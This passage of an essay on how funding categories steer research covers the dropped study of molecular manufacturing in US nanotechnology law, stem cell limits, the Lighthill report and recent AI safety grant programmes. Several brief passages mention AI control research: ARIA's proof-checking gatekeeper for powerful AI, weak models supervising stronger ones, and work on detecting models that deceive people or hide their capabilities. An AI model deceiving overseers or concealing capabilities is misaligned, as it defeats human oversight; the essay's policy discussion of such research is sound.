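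Budget reporting adds to the effect. Each agency works out how much of its spending counts as nanotechnology, and the NNI's budget is the sum of those amounts. An agency can therefore increase the total without doing anything new. The 2024 figure includes NASA work that the agency hadn't reported as nanotechnology in earlier years. The total also includes grants to small businesses, though some agencies don't mention nanotechnology when they invite applications. The National Science and Technology Council's examples for 2023 include new peptides for controlling invasive ants.

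The council also celebrates the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, awarded for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can store gases. Chemists first made them in the late 1980s, more than a decade before the NNI began.

None of this is necessarily dishonest, because the work does fit the definition. Even Drexler agreed that Intel's chips with 65-nanometre features qualified, according to a post reproduced in *TNT Weekly*, from the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. He only wanted people to understand that the word had a new meaning. These examples are also better evidence of how officials count than of how researchers behave. It is much harder to find out how many scientists renamed old projects to win grants.

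### Where did the money go?

The first budget request, for fiscal 2001, was $464 million, according to the House Committee on Science's report on its nanotechnology bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). Research on health, safety, the environment and ethics now falls under the heading "responsible development."

| Fiscal year | Total | Responsible development | Share |
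|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 (request) | $464 million | – | – |
| 2004 (request) | $849 million | – | – |
| 2024 (actual) | $2,248 million | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $2,122 million | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | $1,449 million | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

The 2024 total seems to be the highest so far, excluding emergency money during the pandemic. For 2026, President Trump asked Congress to cut the total by 36% from its 2024 level and funding for responsible development by 71%. His request included nothing for nanotechnology at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which had spent $10.5 million on it in 2024.

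The five headings in the budget are basic research, applications, equipment, education and responsible development. None is specifically for molecular manufacturing, so readers can't tell from the published totals whether anyone is working on it.

### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his interest in nanotechnology, and he became a leading campaigner for a national research programme. But in *Scientific American* in September 2001 he argued that assemblers were impossible. He said an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction takes place, and too sticky to let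 go of the atoms they were holding.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that his designs had no such fingers. They would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines) do, and each molecule's own bonds would hold its atoms together. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and what liquid they would work in. He wrote that they could never make steel or a crystal of silicon if they needed water, and that if they didn't, Drexler was relying on a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

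Drexler answered that he was proposing a factory without enzymes or living cells. Computers would control conveyors and arms that brought the right molecules together at the right angle and kept the wrong ones apart. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, he had calculated that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second with very few errors. Smalley made his best point in his last letter, where he argued that two molecules pushed together by a robot arm will react, but usually not in the way you want. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work.

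Smalley was too confident that controlled synthesis needs water. The National Research Council later noted that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in a watery environment, and that some enzymes work at temperatures and pressures far outside the normal range for life. In June 2004 Drexler wrote in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim. But Drexler had no experiment showing that his dry chemistry worked, and calculations for a few well-chosen reactions couldn't show how long Smalley's list was.

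The exchange ended with Smalley telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He said he had given a talk to about 700 school pupils near Houston. Nearly half of the 30 essays he read beforehand assumed that self-replicating "nanobots" were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. Baum reports that Smalley also thought speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler wanted an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing, and thought that failing to develop it would amount to unilateral disarmament. By the time the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published their letters on 1 December 2003, Congress had already considered and dropped such a review.

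### The change of wording in Congress

Frightening ideas about nanotechnology had reached Congress before that. In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published a gloomy essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". U.S. House staff cited it in their briefing for an April 2003 hearing at which the president of the Foresight Institute testified.

The House first asked for more information. On 1 May its Committee on Science accepted David Wu's proposal for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and Brad Sherman's proposal for a study of safety. It rejected a proposal by Sherman and Chris Bell to reserve at least 5% of the money for research on ethics and society, which would have been about $36 million of the bill's $713 million for fiscal 2004. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development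 Act of 2003*.

The Senate's version became law in December as the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003).

| | House bill, May 2003 | Final Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | "Molecular manufacturing" | "Molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices |
| If feasible | Estimate when it could be commercial and recommend a research agenda | No further task |
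| Safety study | Self-replicating machines, their release into nature, the distribution of molecular manufacturing, "brain extenders", AI and other subjects | Much the same, but without the distribution of molecular manufacturing |
| Concerns for the programme to address | Include "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" | Include AI "which exceeds human capacity" |

In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a pattern, as water does when it freezes. Manufacturers were already using it every day, so an industry newsletter quoted by the Foresight Institute compared the new study to investigating whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. The newsletter's writers at first assumed that politicians had confused self-assembly with assemblers.

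The study was probably removed deliberately. On 13 November, a post on the blog NanoBot (2003) noted that no trace of the original study remained in the Senate bill and asked who had removed it. Nathan Tinker of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, gave a partial answer two months later in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004). The Alliance had told Senator John McCain's staff that the House study was troublesome. It wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with fairly clear markets in the next 15 years or so. Tinker said people were talking about spending $5 million on the study, which he thought would mostly collect information about "things that haven't been done".

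His account shows what the Alliance wanted, but it doesn't prove that McCain's staff changed the wording for that reason. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the idea of a "devious cabal", according to a New Atlantis essay sympathetic to Drexler. He said legitimate scientists had shown no interest in Drexler's ideas (Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*).

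Cost was not a good reason to drop the study. The final Act authorised about $3.7 billion for the four years from fiscal 2005, and a $5 million study would have taken roughly 0.14% of that. Even someone who thought molecular manufacturing very unlikely to work might have paid that much to find out whether the government should take it seriously.

### What did the 2006 review find?

Congress had asked the National Research Council whether self-assembly was feasible. The council's committee easily concluded that it was, since factories used it to make membranes and medical sensors. The committee then chose to consider a broader question, whether anyone could manufacture complex systems with molecular precision. The new wording therefore still allowed an official review of Drexler's ideas, but it did not require the timetable and research agenda that the House had wanted.

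The committee explained that self-assembly alone would not be enough for complex products because it cannot correct mistakes. If each part has a probability *p* of going in wrongly, the probability that all *n* parts are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a hypothetical error rate of one in 10,000, a device with 10,000 parts would be perfect about 37% of the time, and a device with 100,000 parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Makers of complex products therefore have to sort, check and control the parts during assembly, which is closer to Drexler's factory.

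Some early results suggested that this might be possible. In 2004 scientists working with an Australian quantum computing project placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. But the process was extremely slow and difficult, and the committee saw "a vast gulf" between such experiments and mass production.

The committee found Drexler's larger claims hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. His arguments used accepted science, but someone can calculate that a structure would be stable without knowing how to build it. The committee compared this kind of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. Engineers eventually built the rockets, but space elevators remain hypothetical, so the comparison left open whether Drexler's ideas could be realized.

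The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be, or which line of research would lead to it. It thought the government should fund investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations that "link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". It also suggested small studies to test basic principles. The Foresight Institute was fairly pleased with the report and thought it better than earlier ones from Washington (Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*).

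A first experiment need not cost much, so an engineer could follow this advice without already having results to attract funding. In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about £1.7 million over five years to test whether some of the proposed reactions would work on diamond. So at least one public agency was willing to fund this work when it came with a definite experiment, although nobody has yet built anything like an assembler.

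### Fear, science or business?

In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler blamed the exclusion largely on frightening stories about runaway nanobots, which he thought had made molecular manufacturing an embarrassment and turned the programme's leaders against it. Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin (2011) studied Drexler's exchange with Smalley as part of a struggle over what would count as nanotechnology. Patrick McCray's history *The Visioneers* (2012) describes how mainstream scientists distanced themselves from Drexler.

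Smalley's letters support this explanation, since he wrote openly about wanting to calm the public. The final Act fits it less well, because its drafters kept the mentions of self-replicating machines and superhuman AI but dropped the feasibility study. If they had wanted to remove frightening ideas, they would presumably have removed those two first. Fear may still have played a part, since an official finding that assemblers were feasible might have alarmed people more than a list of concerns that few would read.

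The other explanation is that scientists found the idea unpromising. This probably accounts for many grant decisions, because reviewers want evidence and molecular manufacturing had very little. The committee also reported that most researchers in the field thought it too early to predict what such systems could do. But this explains the change in the Act much less well. Congress dropped the feasibility study more than two years before the committee reported, and uncertainty about whether the idea would work was a good reason to keep the study.

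The best-documented motive for the change in the Act is commercial. Tinker said openly that his companies wanted the money to go to products they could sell within 15 years. Most likely, business interests got rid of the study, a lack of experiments kept molecular manufacturing from getting grants, and fear made respectable scientists keener to distance themselves from it. Only the first of these explanations has much direct evidence.

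Government files probably contain better evidence. Drafts and emails from McCain's office could show who changed the wording and why. Reviewers' comments on rejected proposals could show whether they objected to the chemistry or to the association with Drexler. Comparing molecular manufacturing with equally speculative ideas that frightened nobody would also help. Stigma would be the better explanation if reviewers funded those ideas despite a lack of early results, and caution if they rejected them too. If hardly anyone applied for money to work on assemblers, researchers may have given up before reviewers could treat them unfairly.

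### Keeping the promise without the goal

The New Atlantis essay argues that politicians thought they were paying for Drexler's vision. It quotes Michael Burgess, a Texas congressman, who spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Some members probably did think so, but the House committee mostly promised better electronics, materials and medicine in its own report, so many of the others must have known what they were funding.

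A sensible government might well have spent most of the money the same way. But a programme can keep a field's name and use its promise to help win funding while dropping both its ambitious goal and the study of its risks. The money goes to whatever fits the definition and works soonest, so no official has to decide to abandon the distant goal. Once nobody in the programme is working towards self-replicating machines, there also seems to be little reason to study how to make them safe.

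The label has since moved even further from Drexler's meaning. In 2025 the National Academies recommended that Congress reauthorise the programme as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and focus it on maintaining laboratories and equipment.

Sherman's concern about superhuman AI has had a similar fate. The 2003 Act required the programme to consider the use of nanotechnology in developing AI "which exceeds human capacity". In the budget chapter of the 2026 supplement, AI appears mainly as a reason to build more efficient chips.

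## How do funding categories steer AI research?

The history of one nanotechnology programme can't show how strongly funding rules steer scientists in general. Medical research provides better measurements because the US government has restricted one kind of work there and offered extra money for others.

### The stem cell limits of 2001

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can become any type of cell in the body. Many people objected because scientists had to destroy embryos to get the cells. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal grants for embryonic stem cell research could pay only for work on cell lines that already existed. Researchers could still make new lines with private or state money, but anyone who also had a federal grant had to do that work in a separate laboratory.

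Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American research suffered. They counted how many later papers by American and by foreign authors cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells. America's share of these citations might have changed even without the new rule, so they also counted citations to 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. RNA interference was an American breakthrough of about the same age and importance, and the new rule didn't affect it.

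American stem cell output was 35% to 40% lower than expected. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose that American and foreign papers on RNA interference both double. Foreign stem cell papers also double, from 50 to 100, but American ones rise only from 50 to 60. Without the rule, there should have been about 100 American stem cell papers too, so the shortfall is 40%.

The shortfall was 59% in 2002–2003 and 29% in 2004–2007. By 2007 it was too small to distinguish from zero. Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. Rich universities could find other money: Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006.

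The rule can't explain all of this, because American output was already down by about half in 2001. Bush announced his decision only in August of that year, and a project usually takes at least six months to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty around the 2000 election had discouraged researchers. When they used other stem cell research as the comparison, they found a clear gap only in 2002 and 2003, perhaps because scientists had moved from one to the other. A government can apparently discourage research by leaving people unsure whether they can continue it.

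The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* presents the opposite case, that the limits increased total funding by bringing in states, companies and philanthropists. All three did fund research, but the states were slow. New Jersey was the first to award research grants, in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

### Paying scientists to change subject

Offering money for a topic steers research less than one might expect. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. He compared the text of each call with what scientists had already published and looked at who applied.

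Most applicants were already working on something close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. A larger budget also attracted more applicants, but made much less difference. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%. That is not a big change. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, gives the example of moving from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, with the same laboratory animals and methods. The abstract of an early version of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a "qualitatively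 small" change at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding.

Myers also compared winners with equally good applicants who lost because the money ran out. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. Dinerstein explains that Myers measured closeness by shared vocabulary. Some of the apparent change could therefore be in how scientists described their work. The calls may still be worth the money, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

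AI researchers may be able to change topics more easily than biologists. A mathematician who moves into AI safety needs time to read, while a biologist who changes topics may need a new colony of mice. Experiments on large AI models do require expensive computing, however. A funder who creates a new category should still expect most early applications to come from people already doing similar work, and many of them to leave when the funding ends.

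### Lighthill's three boxes

Half a century ago, Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most of the country's academic science, asked Sir James Lighthill for an independent view of AI research. Lighthill was a distinguished applied mathematician but not an AI researcher. He described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as the view of "a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to people. In it, he divided the field into three categories.

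| Category | Work it covered | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: Advanced Automation | Machines that replace people at specific industrial, military, mathematical or scientific tasks | Worth supporting |
| B: Building Robots, or "Bridge Activity" | Robots and programs built neither for a practical use nor to study the brain | Worthwhile only if it helps A or C |
| C: Central Nervous System | Computer models for neuroscience and psychology | Worth supporting |

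Lighthill had evidence for these verdicts. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) explains that he saw tangible gains in factory automation and benefits to psychology and neurology, but was far more dismissive of "pure" AI research. The council had also strongly signalled what it expected him to find. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) traces the report to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

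The categories largely determined the verdict in advance. If B is by definition a bridge between A and C, it can be justified only by what it does for them. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected that the scheme had no place for the field's main scientific activity. He meant the study of how problem-solving works in general, whether or not it has a use or brains do it the same way. Anyone aiming at human-level AI would have had to apply under B.

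The council published the report and several replies as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Many histories say the government relied on the report when it ended support for AI at most British universities. KubeDojo's *The Lighthill Devastation*, an unsigned history, calls the usual story that the report was a death sentence for British AI "too blunt". It adds that AI returned to British industrial funding in the early 1980s under the name "IKBS", short for intelligent knowledge-based systems. The new name suited people who wanted to fund useful expert systems without reopening the argument about robots.

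Lighthill was right that much of the work in B had fallen short of its promises, but his categories were a poor guide to where general AI would come from. The neural networks behind today's language models began as models of the brain, which would have put them in C. Geoffrey Hinton, who did as much as anyone to develop them, took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s under Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the people who had replied to Lighthill.

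### Narrow and general AI in 2016

In October 2016, the US National Science and Technology Council published a plan more favorable to general AI, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, alongside the report that put general AI decades away. The plan treated narrow and general AI separately and recommended long-term research on the latter.

The plan also had a passage on long-term safety, which covered AI systems that might improve themselves. It suggested research on how to check that a system still follows its designers' goals, how to confine it during tests, and how to infer what people value. These suggestions were close to what Hallquist wanted in 2013.

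But the plan came with no money. It set out seven priorities, from basic research to training, and left each agency to decide what to fund from its own budget. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, but nobody reserved a share of future budgets for general AI or its safety, so an official could follow the plan by funding better image recognition.

Programmes at DARPA, the defence research agency, show what agencies tended to fund. Its Explainable AI programme aimed to make models' decisions understandable to users, and a later programme, GARD, funded work on defences against inputs designed to fool models. Both were useful safety research, but on systems the armed forces already had or would soon buy. DARPA also funded some work closer to general AI, such as an attempt to give machines the common sense of a small child, but it had no comparable programme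 on keeping general AI under control.

### Where is safety in the federal budget?

The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD) adds up what American agencies spend on computing research. It sorts the money into "program component areas", including one for AI. Agencies can also report AI work under other headings, such as robotics or cybersecurity, and NITRD counts that work separately so it can give a total for AI. The total AI request for fiscal 2025 was a little over $3 billion.

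None of the headings is for AI safety, so the published totals don't show its share. The nanotechnology budget, by contrast, has a line for "responsible development". The one federal grant programme devoted to the safety of machine learning had about $20 million over two years, or roughly 0.3% of the AI total each year. The true share is higher, since DARPA's projects and some of the AI research institutes supported by the National Science Foundation (NSF) also deal with reliability or misuse. How much higher depends on what counts as safety research, for example whether a study of bias in hiring software does.

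The strategic plans have become more explicit about the danger without changing this. The 2023 update mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA, working with NSF and the government's testing centre, to fund research on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. It also promised a new research plan. If that plan has a budget line for any of these areas, Congress will be able to see whether the research is funded.

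### Do public categories still matter?

Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, more than thirty times the federal research request. Much of that money goes on data centres and sales staff, so the ratio overstates the gap in research funding, but the gap is still large. Changing a public funding category will therefore do little to speed up or slow down the leading companies.

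Companies use vague categories too. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that AGI attracts enormous investment partly because nobody has defined it clearly. A company that makes a broad promise can change its product or its story after a disappointment. A company that promises insulin can't do this as easily, because everyone can tell whether insulin works. Belsunces Gonçalves also doubts that AGI is technically feasible, which is much harder to argue now than it was a few years ago, but the point about vague promises doesn't depend on that.

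Public money matters most where companies have little reason to spend their own. Companies will pay to stop a chatbot from insulting customers, but they have less reason to fund research that might show their whole approach is unsafe, or a method that helps every competitor equally. Sarma and colleagues want lasting public support for AI tests run outside the frontier companies, and want to bring in people such as econometricians and historians of technology to challenge the usual forecasts. They name NSF, DARPA and the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, as suitable funders.

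The stem cell study supports this division of labour. Only researchers with access to private money got around the federal limits fairly quickly. In AI, the people with private money are mostly building more capable systems. A public funder can't slow them down, but it can have a large effect on academics who want to study safety and have no other source of funding.

### Three attempts at a safety category

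Since 2023, American and British funders have each tried giving safety a heading of its own.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Safeguarded AI | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | NSF, with the foundations Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures | Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | UK AI Security Institute, with other governments, companies and charities |
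| Started | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Budget | About $20 million | £59 million | £15 million at first, £27 million by February 2026 |
| Who could apply | American universities and non-profits | Universities, companies and other research groups | Researchers in Britain and abroad |
| Grants | $10.9 million in the first round | Separate calls for theory, machine learning and applications | £50,000 to £1 million each, with 60 projects in the first round |

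NSF wrote the most careful definition. Applicants had to show how they would make a system safe even in conditions its designers had not foreseen. NSF also ruled out proposals that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at its ordinary task. Even so, many of the first grants went to work on robots, vehicles and other machines with sensors. Engineers already had methods for proving that such machines stay within safe limits, so they could apply without changing their research much, as Myers would have predicted. Some of their methods may work for more general systems, but it is hard to specify safe limits for a system that can do almost anything on a computer.

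ARIA funded a more specific idea. Its programme director, David Dalrymple, wanted to build a "gatekeeper", a system that checks what a powerful AI proposes to do. For a task such as balancing an electricity grid, people would write a mathematical model of the grid and a list of things that must never happen. The AI would have to prove that its plan keeps the chance of those things below an agreed limit, and the gatekeeper would reject any plan without such a proof. This could work for an AI much more capable than today's, because checking a proof is far easier than finding it. But the proof is only as good as the model it relies on, and nobody knows how to write such a model for a job like running a company.

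The Alignment Project has the best answer to the cost of changing subject. The institute published research questions in the terms of other fields, such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, so a specialist in game theory can work on how to get honest answers from an AI system without first becoming an expert on AI. If all £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, far below Myers's $4 million. Letting researchers use the expertise they already have is therefore about the only approach the project can afford.

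Most of the 60 projects have been running for less than a year, so it is too early to expect important results. A more immediate worry is the corporate funding. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the original partners, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. Their money and computing power make the project larger, but the public funder has to be free to support work that embarrasses them.

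### What changed when the institutes dropped "safety"?

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. But it kept testing frontier models and researching loss of control, and it launched the Alignment Project five months after the renaming. Its work relevant to human-level AI therefore increased after the change of name.

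The United States went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship, and told the centre to assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign rules. The centre continued the institute's work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February, and staff spent that spring expecting dismissals across their parent agency.

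In March 2025, before the institute's name changed, *Wired* reported that the government had asked the institute's outside partners to give priority to reducing "ideological bias", in a new research agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". A university group that had planned its work around those phrases would reasonably have wondered whether to continue. Judging by what happened to stem cell research in 2001, some groups would probably drop the subject before anyone told them to.

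A new name can also protect research. "Security" appeals to politicians who associate "safety" with censorship, and testing whether a model can help build a weapon fits either word. But "security" covers theft, sabotage and terrorism more naturally than an AI system that misleads its own developers with no enemy involved. A future minister who wanted to save money could say that research on such systems was never part of the job. The British institute's budget for alignment research is therefore a better sign of its priorities than its name.

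### How to write a better category

A funder should describe the problem it wants solved, rather than a technology or a virtue such as trustworthiness. Almost any proposal could fit under "trustworthy AI", but "methods for detecting when a model deceives people who know less than it does" is narrow enough for reviewers to tell whether a proposal is about it. The description should also leave the method open. Lighthill mistakenly decided which kinds of work could matter before anyone knew which would succeed.

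Research on future AI systems, like research on molecular manufacturing, needs a first experiment to compete for grants. One way to design one is to reproduce the future problem on a small scale. In 2023, to study how people might supervise a machine more capable than themselves, OpenAI researchers had a much weaker model, GPT-2, supervise the training of GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, though worse than it could have done if trained on correct answers. The experiment gives researchers something to measure and improve, although it doesn't show that people could control a superintelligence. A funder could ask every applicant to explain how their results should change as the gap in ability between supervisor and model grows.

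*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which American academics considered hypothetical grants of different lengths and sizes. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on those without tenure. Both longer and larger grants made researchers care less about speed. So a funder who wants young researchers to work on a distant problem probably has to offer them a secure job as well as a project. In AI, the models that a five-year grant was meant to study can also become obsolete before the grant ends, which is another reason to tie it to a problem.

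Funders find it hard to tell when applicants have relabelled work they would have done anyway. If a funder spends £20 million on 60 projects and 40 of them would have gone ahead under another name, it has paid £1 million for each new project, three times the apparent price. Comparing each proposal with the applicant's earlier papers is an unreliable test, because the best experts on a problem will also have worked on it before. It would be more useful to ask applicants what they would do without the grant, and to let some reviewers read the plan of experiments without the title or introduction. If those reviewers can't tell that it is a safety project, it probably isn't one. A funder could also pay openly for the cost of changing subject, which Myers says virtually no major agency does.

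Some safety research also makes AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly because it is hard to write down a safe goal. Five years later the same technique helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, and the commercial race that followed left less time for safety. A grant of a few hundred thousand pounds is tiny compared with what companies spend, but its effect may not be small, because a good idea can be developed with little money.

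Refusing to fund anything with a commercial use would be a mistake, since nobody will adopt a safety method that makes a system useless. NSF's exclusion is a better rule, and a funder can test whether a project falls under it. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models and found that scores on several popular safety tests mostly rose with general ability. Companies will pay anyway for work that improves only those scores. Public money should go first to projects that could make a system safer without making it more capable, such as better ways to detect when a model is hiding what it can do. If a project would clearly make a system both safer and more capable, the funder should leave it to companies if one would do it within a year or two anyway.

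## Why is it hard to win support for action on a distant threat?

Better funding for AI safety depends on politicians who will spend money now on a benefit that may come long after they leave office. In 2013, Hallquist doubted that many people would make an effort to address a distant problem. Support for action may be weak for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. Voters may not care much about the future, or they may care but not trust the government to deliver. The companies facing the costs may be better organised than everyone else, or officials may have too little evidence to act on.

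### Do voters reward preparation?

The best-known evidence that voters don't reward preparation comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with how they voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When a county received more disaster relief, the president's party did better there. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, and they put the price of one extra vote at about $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no measurable effect on the party's vote.

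The government's priorities shifted in the same direction. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent about one cent, not counting grants to fire departments that were mostly aimed at terrorism.

Preparedness seems to have been excellent value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next election cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million, a saving of $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because flood defences last longer than one cycle, Healy and Malhotra then added the later savings, allowing for 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, and arrived at about $15. The method is reasonable, but the statistical margin of error alone gives a range of roughly $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and the next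 project on the list would probably save less.

Healy and Malhotra's tests suggest that short-sightedness wasn't the main reason voters ignored preparedness projects, despite the word "myopic" in the paper's title. Voters ignored these projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. They also ignored relief that paid for shared needs such as clearing debris, and rewarded only money that went directly to people and businesses. A likely explanation is that voters notice a cheque but may never hear about a stronger levee, though county totals can't show what individual voters knew.

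Most AI safety measures have the same political disadvantage as a levee. If a testing institute prevents a disaster, voters don't see the disaster they avoided or receive a relief cheque.

### Impatience or distrust?

Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested voters' reasons more directly in a 2008 survey experiment, reported in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012). They asked Americans about a plan to raise taxes slightly and trim public pensions now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. Some people read that the pension system would otherwise run short of money in five years, and others read that this would happen in 40 years. Support was nearly 20 percent higher among those who read that it would happen in five years.

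In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard* (2013), Jacobs and Matthews explain that people were less willing to support a reform with delayed benefits mostly because they doubted they would ever see those benefits. The forecasts might be wrong, or a later government might spend the money on fighter jets. Impatience and the fear of dying before the benefits arrived explained little of the difference in support. That difference shrank significantly when respondents read that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping". The delay mattered only to people who had little trust in government.

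Impatience is hard to separate from doubt because later benefits are usually also less certain. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard survey methods tend to confuse the two. Jacobs and Matthews relied on indirect signs of impatience, so they may have missed some of it.

A later British experiment also suggests that voters are not very selfish about when a policy pays off. In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) asked 2,405 people to choose between pairs of policies that would save lives at different costs and dates. People were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that paid off shortly after their own deaths than one that paid off while they were alive, and 14 points less likely if it paid off long afterwards. But he found no distinct drop in support at the end of a person's life. The number of lives saved also mattered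 much more than the date, and people preferred a large benefit later to a small one soon.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to prepare for AI, but the respondents read how many lives each policy was expected to save. Nobody can give real voters a credible estimate like that for a law on frontier models.

### Does it help to make the danger feel close?

Campaigners often assume that people ignore a distant danger because it feels remote, and that making it feel closer will get them to act. Part of the scientific basis for this assumption is construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. A year before a friend's wedding, people think about love and celebration, but the day before, they think about what to wear.

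The theory has not replicated well. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla et al., 2025) tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. About a quarter of them repeated a well-known 1998 experiment on distance in time, in which people choose between describing an action by its purpose, the more abstract choice, or by its practical steps. The original study found an effect of 0.92 standard deviations, and the new one found 0.08. At the original effect size, a random person thinking about the distant future would give more abstract answers than a random person thinking about the near future about 74% of the time, compared with 52% at the new effect size and 50% if there were no effect.

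In defense of the theory, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* attributes the smaller effect to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak manipulations, and reports a reanalysis and a new study that both found an effect of distance in time. That explanation might be right, but if the effect disappears whenever participants are a little distracted, it won't be much use in a political campaign.

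Campaigners have spent years trying to make climate change feel closer, but this may not lead people to act. *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 40 surveys and 34 experiments. In the surveys, people who saw climate change as distant tended to do less about it (a correlation of −0.24). In the experiments, attempts to make it feel closer had almost no effect on action (0.03). Perhaps people see a problem as close because they already care about it. Langlais and colleagues think the best-designed interventions could still have a modest effect on what people intend to do.

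Distance may also be a smaller obstacle than campaigners think. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reports that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby. Almost half of Americans in surveys from 1997 thought it had already begun, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). Focusing on nearby effects can still change how people think about the danger. In two experiments described in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, people who focused on distant effects relied more on their scepticism, while those who focused on nearby effects relied more on fear.

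### Who pays and who benefits?

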